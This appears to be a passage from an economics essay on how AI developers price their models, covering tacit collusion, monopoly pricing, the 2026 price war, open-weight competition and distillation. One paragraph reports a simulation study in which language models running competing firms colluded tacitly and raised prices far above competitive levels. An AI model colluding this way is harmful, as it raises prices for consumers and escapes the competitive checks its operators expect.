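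Amodei himself raised the counter-argument that if AI models can build new AI models, the skill that protects existing developers could spread to everyone. He thought this would happen only in the distant future, and would commoditize the whole economy at once, including AI. Patel replied that AI research depends unusually heavily on raw intelligence, and that its methods already spread faster than most technologies. If so, AI developers might lose their protection well before drug companies or banks do. In the entry example, a newcomer's chance of success would then rise toward certainty, and the market would go from four very profitable firms to seven that barely break even.

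### High prices without an agreement

Sellers in Bertrand's model compete only once, as Narayanan and Kapur acknowledge. Real developers compete month after month, so each can punish a rival that undercuts it. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) defines tacit collusion as the ability of a group of firms to coordinate on higher prices or profits without an explicit agreement.

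Suppose two developers both charge the monopoly price of $31.50 and split the $812 billion. One that undercuts the other doubles its earnings until the other responds, but then earns nothing if the price war is permanent. With *n* firms, staying loyal pays if

*d ≥ 1 − 1 ÷ n*

where *d* is what a dollar earned one period later is worth today, and a period is the time rivals need to respond. For two firms *d* must be at least 0.5, and for seven at least 0.86. Developers publish their prices, so rivals could respond within a week, and a dollar next week is worth almost a dollar now. By this test even seven developers could keep the price at $31.50.

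The test shows only that collusion is possible. The developers would have to settle on a price without talking to each other, and settle on a new one whenever somebody released a better model. They could not see rivals' private discounts to large customers. Narayanan and Kapur argue that a company outside the group with a cheap, adequate model could also ruin the arrangement.

Prices look fairly stable. The closed models studied by Demirer and colleagues changed price in 0.9 percent of weekly observations, weighted by usage, compared with 10.5 percent for open models. Collusion would produce this pattern, but so would the common practice of launching a new model at its predecessor's price and leaving it there. OpenAI's 80 percent price cut in the summer of 2026 is hard to reconcile with successful collusion.

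Coordination may become easier if companies let AI models make their business decisions. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) put language models in charge of competing firms in simulated markets. The models colluded tacitly and pushed prices up to 200 percent above the level at which each firm does the best it can given what the others do. Requiring a few dominant firms to respond competitively disrupted the collusion. The simulations do not show that AI developers set their own prices this way.

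### What a monopolist would charge

A developer without rivals would charge $31.50, sell 28.5 billion tasks and earn $812 billion before fixed costs. It would leave another 28.5 billion tasks undone, although customers value them at more than the $3 each one costs. In the earlier example of dividing $57, the lone developer could charge $59 for a $60 task because it knew exactly what its customer would pay. A monopolist that knew this about every customer and could charge each a different price would sell all 57 billion tasks and earn about $1,625 billion.

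Sellers can get part of the way there by charging two fees. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a country that buys its AI from one foreign supplier. Each business that adopts AI pays an *access fee* to use it at all and a *usage fee* on each unit it produces. The supplier can raise the fees only until businesses would rather go back to human workers. For any access fee, the highest possible usage fee is

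*m × (F ÷ (F + A))^(1 ÷ (σ − 1)) − s*

Here *m* is the cost of producing a unit without AI, *s* is the cost of the skilled labor still needed with AI, *A* is the access fee and *F* is the business's other fixed cost. *σ* measures how readily consumers switch between competing businesses. Suppose *m* is $60, *s* is $10 and *σ* is 3. With no access fee, the supplier can charge up to $50 per unit. If it sets an access fee equal to *F*, the limit drops to about $32, because a business that went back to human workers would also save the access fee. The limit also falls as AI spreads, because displaced workers accept lower pay, which reduces *m*.

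Athey and Scott Morton find that the monopolist typically charges as much as this limit allows. A government that caps only the usage fee therefore lets the monopolist raise the access fee, which drives some businesses out of the market and leaves consumers with less choice. In the textbook case, a monopolist keeps the usage fee low and profits through the access fee, because the access fee doesn't discourage use. Here both fees reduce the country's income, which reduces the spending that the monopolist profits from.

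AI developers do not seem to be charging all they could. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, interprets simple per-token prices as a sign that developers are putting adoption and growth ahead of short-term profit. In its model, when a cheap open-source rival appears, the customers who value AI least switch to it and those who value AI most stay, so the developer should cut prices for the customers in between.

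## What the prices of AI models show

If competition is pushing the price of AI labor toward its running cost, prices should be falling. Many are, but "the price of AI" can mean three things. *Price at fixed capability* is the lowest price for a given level of performance. *List price* is the price a developer publishes for a particular model. *Cost per finished task* is what a customer pays in total to get a job done.

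The price of a fixed level of capability, the list price of the best model, and the cost of a finished task can move in different directions. Suppose the best model of 2025 costs $10 per million tokens and uses 200,000 tokens to prepare a tax return, so each return costs $2. In 2026, a small new model does the work equally well with the same number of tokens, at $0.50 per million. The best model of 2026 costs $12 per million tokens and uses 500,000 tokens per return because it checks everything twice. A customer who always buys the best model now pays $6 per return. The price of fixed capability has fallen by 95 percent, the best model's list price has risen by 20 percent, and this customer's cost per return has tripled.

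### Price at fixed capability

In 2025, Epoch AI took the scores of well-known models on six benchmarks and tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match each score. In March 2023, for example, GPT-4 correctly answered 33 percent of a set of PhD-level science questions, at $37.50 per million tokens. A year later Claude 3 Haiku did as well for $0.50, and by December 2024 Phi 4 did better for $0.12. The trend line Epoch AI fitted to these prices falls 40-fold a year.

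Across all the scores, the yearly fall in price ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. The price fell slowest for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on a test of general knowledge and fastest for matching GPT-4o on the science questions, where it went from $7.50 to $0.12 in seven months. The 900-fold figure is what that pace would produce over a full year. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

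Its newer estimate is near the bottom of that range. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in math, science and games of skill, and found that it has fallen about 47 percent per quarter since 2023, which is the 13-fold yearly drop mentioned earlier. Some drops are still much larger. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which cost about $0.30 per question to get 75 percent of the science questions right in January 2025. In mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 per question.

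In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found a much slower fall using a method closer to the one governments use to adjust inflation figures for improvements in computers. He or she combined 21,024 list prices with an estimate of each model's capability, and calculated how the typical price per token changed at constant capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, this adjusted price fell about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent. The fall came entirely from new models that offered more for similar money, because models already on sale mostly kept their prices. From January to July 2026, the adjusted price did not fall.

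Much of the disagreement comes from which models count. Roodman tracks the lowest price for reaching a given score, whereas Zhu weights every listing equally, including expensive ones that few customers choose. For 56 models with 2025 usage data, a related price index of Zhu's fell about 7-fold a year with equal weights and about 20-fold a year when popular models counted for more. But in Zhu's main data, the prices of even the cheapest capable models fell only 37 to 57 percent a year. Zhu notes that the other studies cover different periods and levels of performance. The 13-fold figure is therefore a fair estimate of what a customer with a fixed need and no loyalty could save, but it describes the market as a whole poorly.

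### Why falling prices do not prove falling margins

Suppose a developer charges $4 for a task that costs it $1 in compute, so its gross margin is 75 percent. A year later, better software and cheaper chips have cut the cost to $0.10, and the developer charges $0.40. The price has dropped tenfold, but the gross margin is still 75 percent.

The developer may be worse off than before. It now keeps $0.30 per task instead of $3, so to raise $3 billion for research it must sell ten billion tasks instead of one billion, and there may not be enough demand for that. But a tenfold fall in price does not by itself show that competition has reduced the developer's margin.

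To judge that, one needs to know how fast costs have fallen. Developers don't publish the running cost of each model, but Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found an indirect way to estimate the trend. They recovered old prices from archived web pages covering April 2024 to October 2025, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used on Epoch AI's benchmarks. This gave the cost of running each test, including the extra tokens that recent models use to reason before they answer. They then fitted the equation

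*log(cost of the test) = a + b × score + c × time*

where *c* gives the rate at which the cost changes for models with the same score. In their main estimates they left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost.

They then repeated the calculation with open-weight models only. Competition keeps hosts' prices for these models close to cost, as with Llama 3, so price trends should roughly follow cost trends. Finally, they removed the effect of cheaper hardware, which they put at 30 percent a year. They attributed the rest of the price decline to *algorithmic efficiency*, meaning that software gets the same result with less computation.

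| Yearly fall at a fixed score | Science questions | Math problems |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Open-weight models, without cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

Costs therefore seem to have fallen four- to fivefold a year, mostly because of better algorithms. On the science questions, the fall in costs accounts for nearly all of the fall in price. Suppose a closed developer began with a 75 percent gross margin, its costs fell as fast as those of open models, and its prices followed the trend for all models. A year later, its margin would be 71 percent based on the science questions and 38 percent based on the math problems.

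The data are not enough to tell which is closer to the truth. The 90 percent interval for math runs from 5-fold to 26-fold for all models and from 2-fold to 11-fold for open ones, so the real trends could be the same. Closed developers may also have become more efficient faster than open ones, in which case their margins fell less than this comparison suggests. Gundlach and colleagues do suspect that competition caused one sudden price drop, which occurred among closed models with middling scores on the science questions but not among open models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* attributes falling prices to both efficiency and competition, without estimating how much each contributed.

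### List prices at the top of the market

Prices for the most capable models have not fallen as they have for other models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorted models into three tiers using prices from 2020 to 2026. Prices halved about every 1.1 years in the cheapest tier and about every 1.6 years in the middle tier. Prices in the flagship tier showed almost no trend, and time explained only 3 percent of their variation. Du attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and cost on average 31.5 times as much as other models.

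If those trends continue, the ratio of flagship prices to cheap-model prices will grow quickly. Suppose a flagship costs $15 per million tokens and a cheap model costs $0.50, so the flagship costs 30 times as much. After 2.2 years the cheap model would cost about $0.125, and if the flagship still cost $15, it would cost 120 times as much.

Evidence is mixed on whether the gap has already widened. Demirer and colleagues found that the most expensive tenth of models cost 50 to 150 times as much as the cheapest tenth, but the overall spread of prices had been fairly stable since early 2024. Zhu found that the average list price of models on sale rose about 7 percent a year while their capability improved.

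This pattern is consistent with the argument that copying destroys profit. Premise 2 requires close substitutes, and customers have many more of these for last year's performance than for the best available. Prices should therefore fall first and furthest for models below the frontier, where free models also push prices down. But steady flagship prices do not prove that flagships are very profitable, because a new flagship may cost more to run than the one it replaces.

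### What a finished task costs

Customers care less about the price of a token than about the cost of getting a job done, which is

*price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed*

Suppose a cheap model costs $1 per million tokens, uses 500,000 tokens per attempt at fixing a software bug, and succeeds one time in ten. Each fixed bug then costs $5. A better model costs $8 per million tokens, uses the same number of tokens per attempt, and succeeds eight times in ten, so it also costs $5 per fixed bug. The customer would choose the better model because it leaves fewer failed attempts to check. A developer can therefore charge eight times as much per token as a rival and still get the customer, which helps explain why cheap models have not forced down the prices of flagship models.

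There is less evidence on this measure. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running an entire benchmark, regardless of the score, had stayed flat or risen. Newer models are often larger and reason for longer, and completing a set of programming tasks with some of them cost thousands of dollars. Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted cost per completed task had fallen, but had only one count of the tokens each model used, from the summer of 2026, and had to assume it also applied to earlier months.

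The cost per task for a fixed level of performance seems to be dropping fast. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post from August 2026, calculates that a given level costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier. Average prices can still hold steady if customers keep moving to better models, as they did on OpenRouter. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token there stayed roughly constant in 2025, although any given level of performance became much cheaper. *LLMs werden radikal billiger* quotes a later version of their study, in which the median capability score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during the year.

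This is encouraging for developers, because many customers used the savings to buy a better model, and a developer that offered one could keep charging about as much as before.

### The price war of 2026

That pattern showed signs of weakening in the second half of 2026. After that summer's price cuts, OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other on September 22. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cost around 40 percent less to run than Opus 5, which was two months old. Anthropic said the new model performed as well as its flagship at the time, Fable 5.1. OpenAI priced its new GPT-6 Sol and Luna models 50 percent below its existing promotional price for the previous generation.

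Both companies said they were passing on savings from greater efficiency. That is plausible, given Epoch AI's estimate that the work done by each unit of compute nearly doubled in a year. Greater efficiency explains how the companies could afford to cut prices, but a developer with no close rivals could have kept more of the savings and would have had less reason to sell a cheaper model as good as its own flagship. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at Ramp, told Nolan that the price war was making it harder for the companies to profit. Kharazian added that optimistic investors expect better models to sell for higher prices, which is not how technology markets have usually worked.

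Published prices also leave out private discounts. *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity* (The Information, October 2026) gives the example of Rippling, a human resources software company with hundreds of engineers. In May, Anthropic's models did 57 percent of the engineers' coding work and OpenAI's did 16 percent. By October, OpenAI's share had risen to 52 percent. Anthropic's had fallen to 18 percent, according to *OpenAI降价抢单成效显著 多家Anthropic客户编码* (Sina Finance, 2026), a Chinese summary of the report. Rippling's chief executive said the company wanted to cut costs and found OpenAI cheaper.

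Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic’s Margin, OpenAI’s Opportunity*, describes other customers from the same report. Replit, which makes an app for writing software with AI, had planned to stay with Anthropic. But Anthropic would not renew an earlier discount unless Replit committed to spending more, and OpenAI offered more than 30 percent off a contract worth over $100 million a year. Replit moved most of its AI spending to OpenAI. It changed the code in hours and moved its products in a few days, less time than it had spent negotiating its earlier contract with Anthropic. A US bank doubled its ChatGPT accounts to 500 and still paid roughly $40,000 a year, or less than $7 per account per month, compared with a typical price of more than $20.

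Developers designed some offers to make later switching harder. OpenAI offered the training company DataCamp 40 percent off if its staff used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, rather than a competing one such as Claude Code. If engineers get used to Codex, OpenAI may be able to charge DataCamp more later. A low price therefore does not necessarily mean that the developer expects prices to stay low.

Discounts of this size would be expensive for Anthropic to match. Parekh reports that Anthropic has told partners it makes a gross margin of around 75 percent on existing models. On $100 of sales at list price, that leaves $75 after compute. With a 40 percent discount, the customer would pay $60, compute would still cost $25, and Anthropic would keep $35. It would need to sell more than twice as much to make the same gross profit, unless its costs fell too. OpenAI has less room to cut prices, since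 by Parekh's account it expected to spend well over its revenue on compute in 2026. That spending includes research, so it doesn't show that OpenAI loses money on each task. But it suggests that investors are paying for part of the price war, which can't continue indefinitely.

Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic said in its amended share-sale filing that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts had reduced the growth from higher usage by about $600 million. With the same usage and no price cuts or discounts, revenue would have grown by 52 percent instead of 47 percent, to about $17.6 billion.

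The loss was therefore about 3 percent of potential revenue, which is small for what newspapers were calling a price war. But the figure is rough. It may overstate the cost of the cuts, because lower prices presumably brought in some of the extra usage. It also leaves out the revenue Anthropic lost when customers such as Rippling moved their work to OpenAI, and it barely reflects the Opus 5.5 price cut, because Anthropic released that model only eight days before the quarter ended.

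### How readily customers respond to price

Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 1 percent price cut brings a host about 1.1 percent more usage, which suggests that customers are not very sensitive to price. At that rate, a 40 percent cut would have raised OpenAI's share of Rippling's coding work from 16 percent to about 28 percent, but the share actually rose to 52 percent.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The estimate uses day-to-day differences between companies hosting the same model, so it misses customers who take a few months to move. Demirer and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of price on demand from the effect of demand on price. In Rippling's case, the models on offer changed as well as the price. OpenAI had released a new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in early September, and some engineers may have preferred it. The Information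 was also reporting on customers who had switched, and they are unlikely to be typical.

Companies that resell AI inside their own products probably respond most strongly to lower prices. Replit earns the difference between what its users pay and what it pays AI developers, so a 30 percent discount directly increases its margin. Parekh expects such companies to switch the fastest. A bank that pays $40,000 a year for AI has far less to gain, and may decide that switching isn't worth the trouble of approving a new supplier.

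Customers also switch models for reasons other than price. On OpenRouter in 2025, the most-used model usually kept its position for only a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point. Closed models rarely changed their prices, so much of the switching must have been to models that were new or better suited to the job. A developer with a better model can win customers without cutting its price, but it may lose them again as soon as a rival releases something better.

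Few customers buy only from the cheapest seller, as they would in Bertrand's model. Rippling still gave Anthropic 18 percent of its coding work in October, and about 30 percent went to neither company. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers on OpenRouter mostly used models close to the frontier, while people translating text or writing role-play stories used much weaker ones. A developer can therefore lose most of its translation business to a cheap model and still charge a high price for difficult programming, but only while its model remains noticeably better at that work.

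## How free models limit what developers can charge

Anthropic and OpenAI both have to recover the cost of training, so neither wants prices to fall far. A company that runs an open-weight model has no training cost to recover, because it downloads the parameters for free and pays only for compute. Customers can therefore switch to such a company even if Anthropic and OpenAI stop undercutting each other.

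### Competition among hosts

A developer that publishes a model's parameters gives up most of its control over the price. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, report that on OpenRouter only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold GPT-5, whereas 16 hosts sold the open model DeepSeek-V3. Some closed models also have several sellers, but this makes little difference to the developer's control over the price. Five services offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, though the correlation was weak (−0.23).

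GLM-5.3, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in August 2026, has even more hosts. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* compares 24 of them, at prices from $0.12 to $2.52 per million tokens. In Bertrand's market, they would all charge the same price. OpenRouter's *Z.ai* page for the model lists more than a dozen offers at exactly $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, and several others advertised as discounts from those prices. Many hosts seem to copy a standard price rather than try to undercut it.

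Customers who pay more are partly paying for speed. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models at competing hosts and found that expensive hosts were consistently faster but no more accurate. Some hosts ran the same model badly. On one set of math problems, a Llama model got between 40 and 75 percent right, depending on the host. Customers who cannot tell which cheap hosts run models well may sensibly pay more for a familiar one. Those who tested the hosts could typically pay half what the most expensive host charges without losing accuracy.

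Hosts' prices are therefore close to running cost but still above it. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that Fireworks, a large host, has a gross margin of about 50 percent, so it charges roughly twice its direct costs. That is close to the earlier finding for Llama 3. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B* suggests much higher margins, since it puts the hardware cost of running GLM-5.3 at only $0.012 to $0.036 per million tokens. But that figure covers only busy chips doing one kind of coding work, and hosts also pay for idle chips and staff.

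Competition is weaker for the largest open models. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Artificial Analysis lists only seven hosts for one version of it, and the three cheapest, including Moonshot, all charge $2.31 per million tokens.

### The price limit

A customer who can get an open model's work from a host will pay a closed developer at most

*price of the open model + value of the closed model's extra quality*

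If the extra quality consists of making fewer mistakes, its value is

*difference in error rates × cost of a mistake*

Suppose hosts sell the open model's work for $3 a task, and the closed model also costs its developer $3 a task to run. Suppose too that the open model gets 15 percent of contract reviews wrong and the closed one 5 percent. If a mistake costs the client $2,000 on average, the 10-point difference saves the client an average of $200 per review, so the closed model's developer can charge up to $203. The table shows how this limit changes with the task and the gap in error rates.

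| Task | Cost of a mistake | Limit with a 10-point gap | 5-point gap | 1-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing a meeting | $20 | $5.00 | $4.00 | $3.20 |
| Fixing a software bug | $500 | $53 | $28 | $8 |
| Reviewing a contract | $2,000 | $203 | $103 | $23 |

When the gap narrows from 10 points to 1, the developer loses 90 percent of its possible margin on every task. It can still make $20 on a contract, but only 20 cents on a meeting summary. The margin also shrinks as both models become more reliable. If the open model gets 1 percent of contracts wrong and the closed one 0.5 percent, the closed model makes half as many mistakes, but its developer can charge at most $13. To earn more, the developer needs customers to bring harder tasks, on which the open model still fails often.

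These figures are upper limits. A rival closed developer may force the price lower, as in the price war of 2026. Switching costs raise the limit. For example, a customer that would have to spend $10,000 to move 1,000 tasks to the open model will pay up to $10 more per task to avoid switching.

Prices in July 2026 give an idea of the premium that developers can charge for closed models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that running one large set of tests cost $2,437 on Kimi K3, the best open model, $3,443 on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The two closed models therefore cost 41 and 131 percent more than Kimi K3, but they also scored higher and produced tokens more than twice as fast. An older open model, GLM-5.2, cost only $712 but was further behind.

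### How far behind open models are

How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier depends on what is measured. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Epoch AI describes the gap in early 2026 as similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On cybersecurity, Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate was six to seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute had found four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

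*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train their models on tasks that closely resemble a public test, so the private results are probably a better guide to how well the models do on a customer's own work.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras and find that the time open models took to catch up roughly halved from each era to the next. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first version of OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. But the researchers still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own daily work, although Kimi K3 beat it on their tests. They attribute this to both Anthropic's better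 products and the weakness of benchmarks.

### Unused savings

Between May and September 2025, open models handled about 20 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter but brought in only 4 percent of the revenue. They cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens, compared with $1.86 for closed models. Nagle and Yue estimated how much customers could have saved by switching to open models. For each closed model in each week, they looked for an open model that was cheaper and scored higher on a given benchmark. If they found one, they calculated what the closed model's customers would have paid to use it instead. Switching would have cut average prices by about 70 percent and raised benchmark scores by about 14 percent. Scaled up to the whole market, the potential savings came to $24.8 billion for 2025.

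The scaling is rough because OpenRouter handled at most about 1 percent of the market. The more important question is why customers paid more for models that did worse on benchmarks. They may have wanted things that benchmarks don't measure, such as reliability or a supplier that would sign a contract and accept liability. Closed developers can keep charging for those. Or customers may not have got around to switching, in which case the extra revenue was temporary.

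The following year's data support both explanations. Taboga estimates that closed models from the four leading US developers fell from 62 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2026 to 23 percent in July. Many customers evidently could switch, although these developers' token volume there still nearly tripled. Spending moved much less. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports that in June 2026, on a similar service run by Vercel, open models had 29 percent of the tokens and less than 4 percent of the spending, while Anthropic had 32 percent of the tokens and 61 percent of the spending. Anthropic's models therefore brought in about 14 times as much per token as open models.

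Customers of platforms that serve open models find switching unusually easy. But Fortune (2026) reports that only 6.1 percent of the businesses in Ramp's data that pay for AI paid for such a platform in July 2026, up from 4.5 percent in January.

So far, open models have taken a lot of low-priced work and little high-priced work, as expected from the table of price limits. But their share of spending understates their effect on closed developers' profits. If Anthropic cuts a price to stop a customer from leaving for GLM-5.3, it loses revenue and the open model's share doesn't change.

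### DeepSeek R1 and what followed

DeepSeek released R1, the first open model to alarm investors, on January 20, 2025. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on math and science, and DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens while OpenAI charged $60 for the preview version of o1. DeepSeek had reported spending only about $5.6 million to train R1's base model, but that figure left out earlier research and experiments, and some analysts doubted it.

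Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent between January 24 and 27. Taboga explains that investors worried more about chipmakers than AI developers, because cheap training seemed to mean the industry would need fewer chips. They were wrong, and Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion over the year to April 2026. R1 also mattered less than its reputation suggests, and Cloutier and colleagues contend that nobody used it for economically valuable work.

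Investors responded differently to Kimi K3 in July 2026. The largest losses Taboga records were at other Chinese AI developers. Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, fell 35 percent, and MiniMax fell 17 percent. Contracts that track the value of OpenAI and Anthropic fell only 5 and 2 percent. This suggests that a strong new open model does the most harm to companies that sell a similar model and little else. But the evidence is weak because chip stocks were already falling that week, the war between the US and Iran had flared up again, and few people trade the OpenAI and Anthropic contracts.

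Free models limit what closed developers can charge only if someone has enough chips to run them. Moonshot, for example, paused new subscriptions within days of its success because it did not have enough computing capacity.

American developers have responded in different ways. OpenAI published two open models, gpt-oss, in August 2025 but kept its best models closed. Google and Nvidia also release open models. Meta published its Llama models through 2025, but when it launched Muse Spark in April 2026, it offered access only through its own apps and a paid interface. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, publishes many of its Qwen models but has kept some of the most capable closed, including Qwen3-Max.

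### Why developers give models away

Some developers sell something that becomes more valuable when models are free. Nvidia sells chips, which every host of an open model needs. Alibaba rents computers to customers who want to run Qwen. Moonshot sells access to its own model, and had annual revenue of about $300 million in June 2026, when it was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of around $30 billion.

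Free models also spread quickly. Developers have published more than 150,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. People who have learned to work with Qwen may later pay Alibaba for something else. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, so companies that release free models must be counting on longer-term benefits like this one.

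In China, government policy may be a third reason. Taboga describes state investment funds, public computing centers and vouchers that reduce what companies pay for compute. But outsiders can't tell how much of any model's low price comes from this support and how much from good engineering.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, work out when openness is profitable for a developer. In the first of their model's two periods, a developer sets its fee and decides how much to disclose about its model, and a customer, such as a company that makes a coding app, adapts the model to its product. In the second, a rival developer arrives and the customer can switch. The customer's experience with the first model makes it cheaper to stay, but whatever the first developer has published also makes the rival's model cheaper to adapt, which makes switching easier.

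To see how the developer's best choice changes, suppose that full disclosure would save the customer $40,000 on adapting the rival's model and that the two models are otherwise equal.

- If experience saves the customer only $5,000, the developer would have to keep nearly everything secret to hold on to it. It does better to disclose everything, charge a high fee and let the customer leave later. Xu and colleagues call this *Harvest*.
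- If experience saves $25,000, the developer can keep the customer by disclosing less. It still charges a high fee. This is *Defend*.
- If heavy use would raise the saving to $35,000, the developer cuts its fee to encourage that use. It can then disclose more without losing the customer. This is *Dominate*.

Openness is therefore most profitable when customers are either very easy or very hard to lose. A law that required full disclosure could backfire in the *Dominate* case, because the developer could no longer keep its customer. It would then have less reason to charge a low fee, and the customer might adapt the model less.

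The economic model fits Alibaba's cloud business better than it fits Llama. It assumes that the developer collects a fee no matter how much it discloses, but once an AI model's parameters are public, other hosts can serve it and charge less.

### Distillation

Open models catch up partly because their developers can learn from closed ones. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model, the *teacher*, and trains its own model, the *student*, to give similar answers. The student gains some of the teacher's skill, and its developer doesn't have to repeat most of the research that produced that skill.

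In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of doing this on a large scale. It counted more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot and said they focused on coding, tool use and long tasks, which are also Kimi K3's strengths. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data. At 5,000 tokens per answer and $15 per million tokens, all 16 million answers would have cost only $1.2 million.

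Taboga gives a reason to think that copying answers has limits. The student sees only situations that the teacher got into, so it does not learn how to recover from its own mistakes. If it has a probability *ε* of going wrong at each step, the chance that it goes wrong somewhere in a task of *T* steps is

*1 − (1 − ε)^T*

With *ε* at 0.1 percent, that is about 10 percent for a task of 100 steps and 63 percent for one of 1,000. Distillation should therefore narrow the gap most on short tasks and least on long ones, for which closed developers can often charge the most. A developer can make up some of the difference by letting the student practice long tasks after copying the teacher, but must then pay for that training itself.

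Developers of closed models try to make distillation harder. They hide or summarize the reasoning a model writes before it answers, because that reasoning is the most useful material for training a student model. They also slow down accounts that seem to be collecting answers automatically, and disrupt the networks that disguise where requests come from. Some are seeking help from courts and governments. These measures can't stop distillation completely, because developers have to show customers the answers they pay for.

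### Have open models ended the closed business?

Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that free models have limited what developers can charge. By this account, each new generation of closed models costs far more to train and offers a smaller advantage over open alternatives. Others can reproduce everything closed developers have, because the training data come mostly from the public internet and the methods that made DeepSeek efficient are in published reports. Grogan's evidence is that DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1 for less than $6 million, when Amodei had predicted that training a frontier model would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. Grogan adds that running costs are approaching zero.

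The cost comparison is misleading because DeepSeek's figure leaves out research, while Amodei was forecasting the cost of later, more capable models. The bill for testing Kimi K3 showed that running costs at the frontier are not close to zero. Grogan was writing in March 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped that summer, which would not have happened if the business had ended.

The argument is stronger when applied to individual models. Developers of open models have repeatedly matched a closed model within a year, and usually sooner. The developer of a closed model therefore has only a few months to charge a high premium for a given level of performance before free models further limit its price.

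### Who pays for the next open model?

If free models push everyone's profits to zero, it is hard to see who would keep training new ones. Artzi's *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* points out that if the accusations of distillation are true, open models are "largely hitchhiking" on research that closed developers pay for. If closed developers could no longer afford that research, open ones would have less to copy. Progress would slow, and any company that still got ahead would keep its lead longer and could charge more. On this view, open models can reduce closed developers' profits but cannot eliminate them for long.

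This objection has some force, but an open model does not have to be profitable in itself. Nvidia can pay for one out of chip sales, and a government can use taxes. Matching an existing model also costs less than developing the first model at that level. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, released less than six months after GPT-5, came within two points of it on Epoch's capability index with about one-eleventh of the training compute. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but even if it is several times too high, Kimi K2.5 still used much less.

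The bigger risk to the supply of open models is that their developers may choose to stop releasing them. Meta had a very profitable advertising business to pay for Llama and still kept Muse Spark closed. Moonshot's new shareholders may ask why it gives away its main product. If the strongest Chinese developers followed Meta, developers of closed models could charge more for each new advance.

Even if all open releases stopped tomorrow, closed developers could not raise prices for older capabilities, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Hosts could go on selling access to GLM-5.3, so closed developers could charge extra only for what their own models did better.

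## Why software stayed profitable although copies are free

Copying software has cost nothing for decades, and many software companies have also faced free rivals. These companies usually pay little or nothing to run the copies, so Premise 1 fits them even better than it fits AI developers. Yet Narayanan and Kapur point out that enterprise software, the kind businesses buy, has kept gross margins of 75 percent or more for decades.

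Software makers keep substantial profits even after paying for research and sales. NYU Stern's *Margins by Sector (US)* (2026) puts the gross margin of 309 American software makers at 72 percent and their net margin at 25 percent, compared with 38 and 10 percent for all US companies. Return on invested capital, which is yearly profit as a share of the money tied up in the business, is a better guide to economic profit. NYU Stern's *Margin/ ROIC* gives about 50 percent for software and 7 percent for steel. Few investors could earn 50 percent elsewhere, so most of software's return is economic profit, although the data omit start-ups that failed before going public.

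### What kept prices above cost

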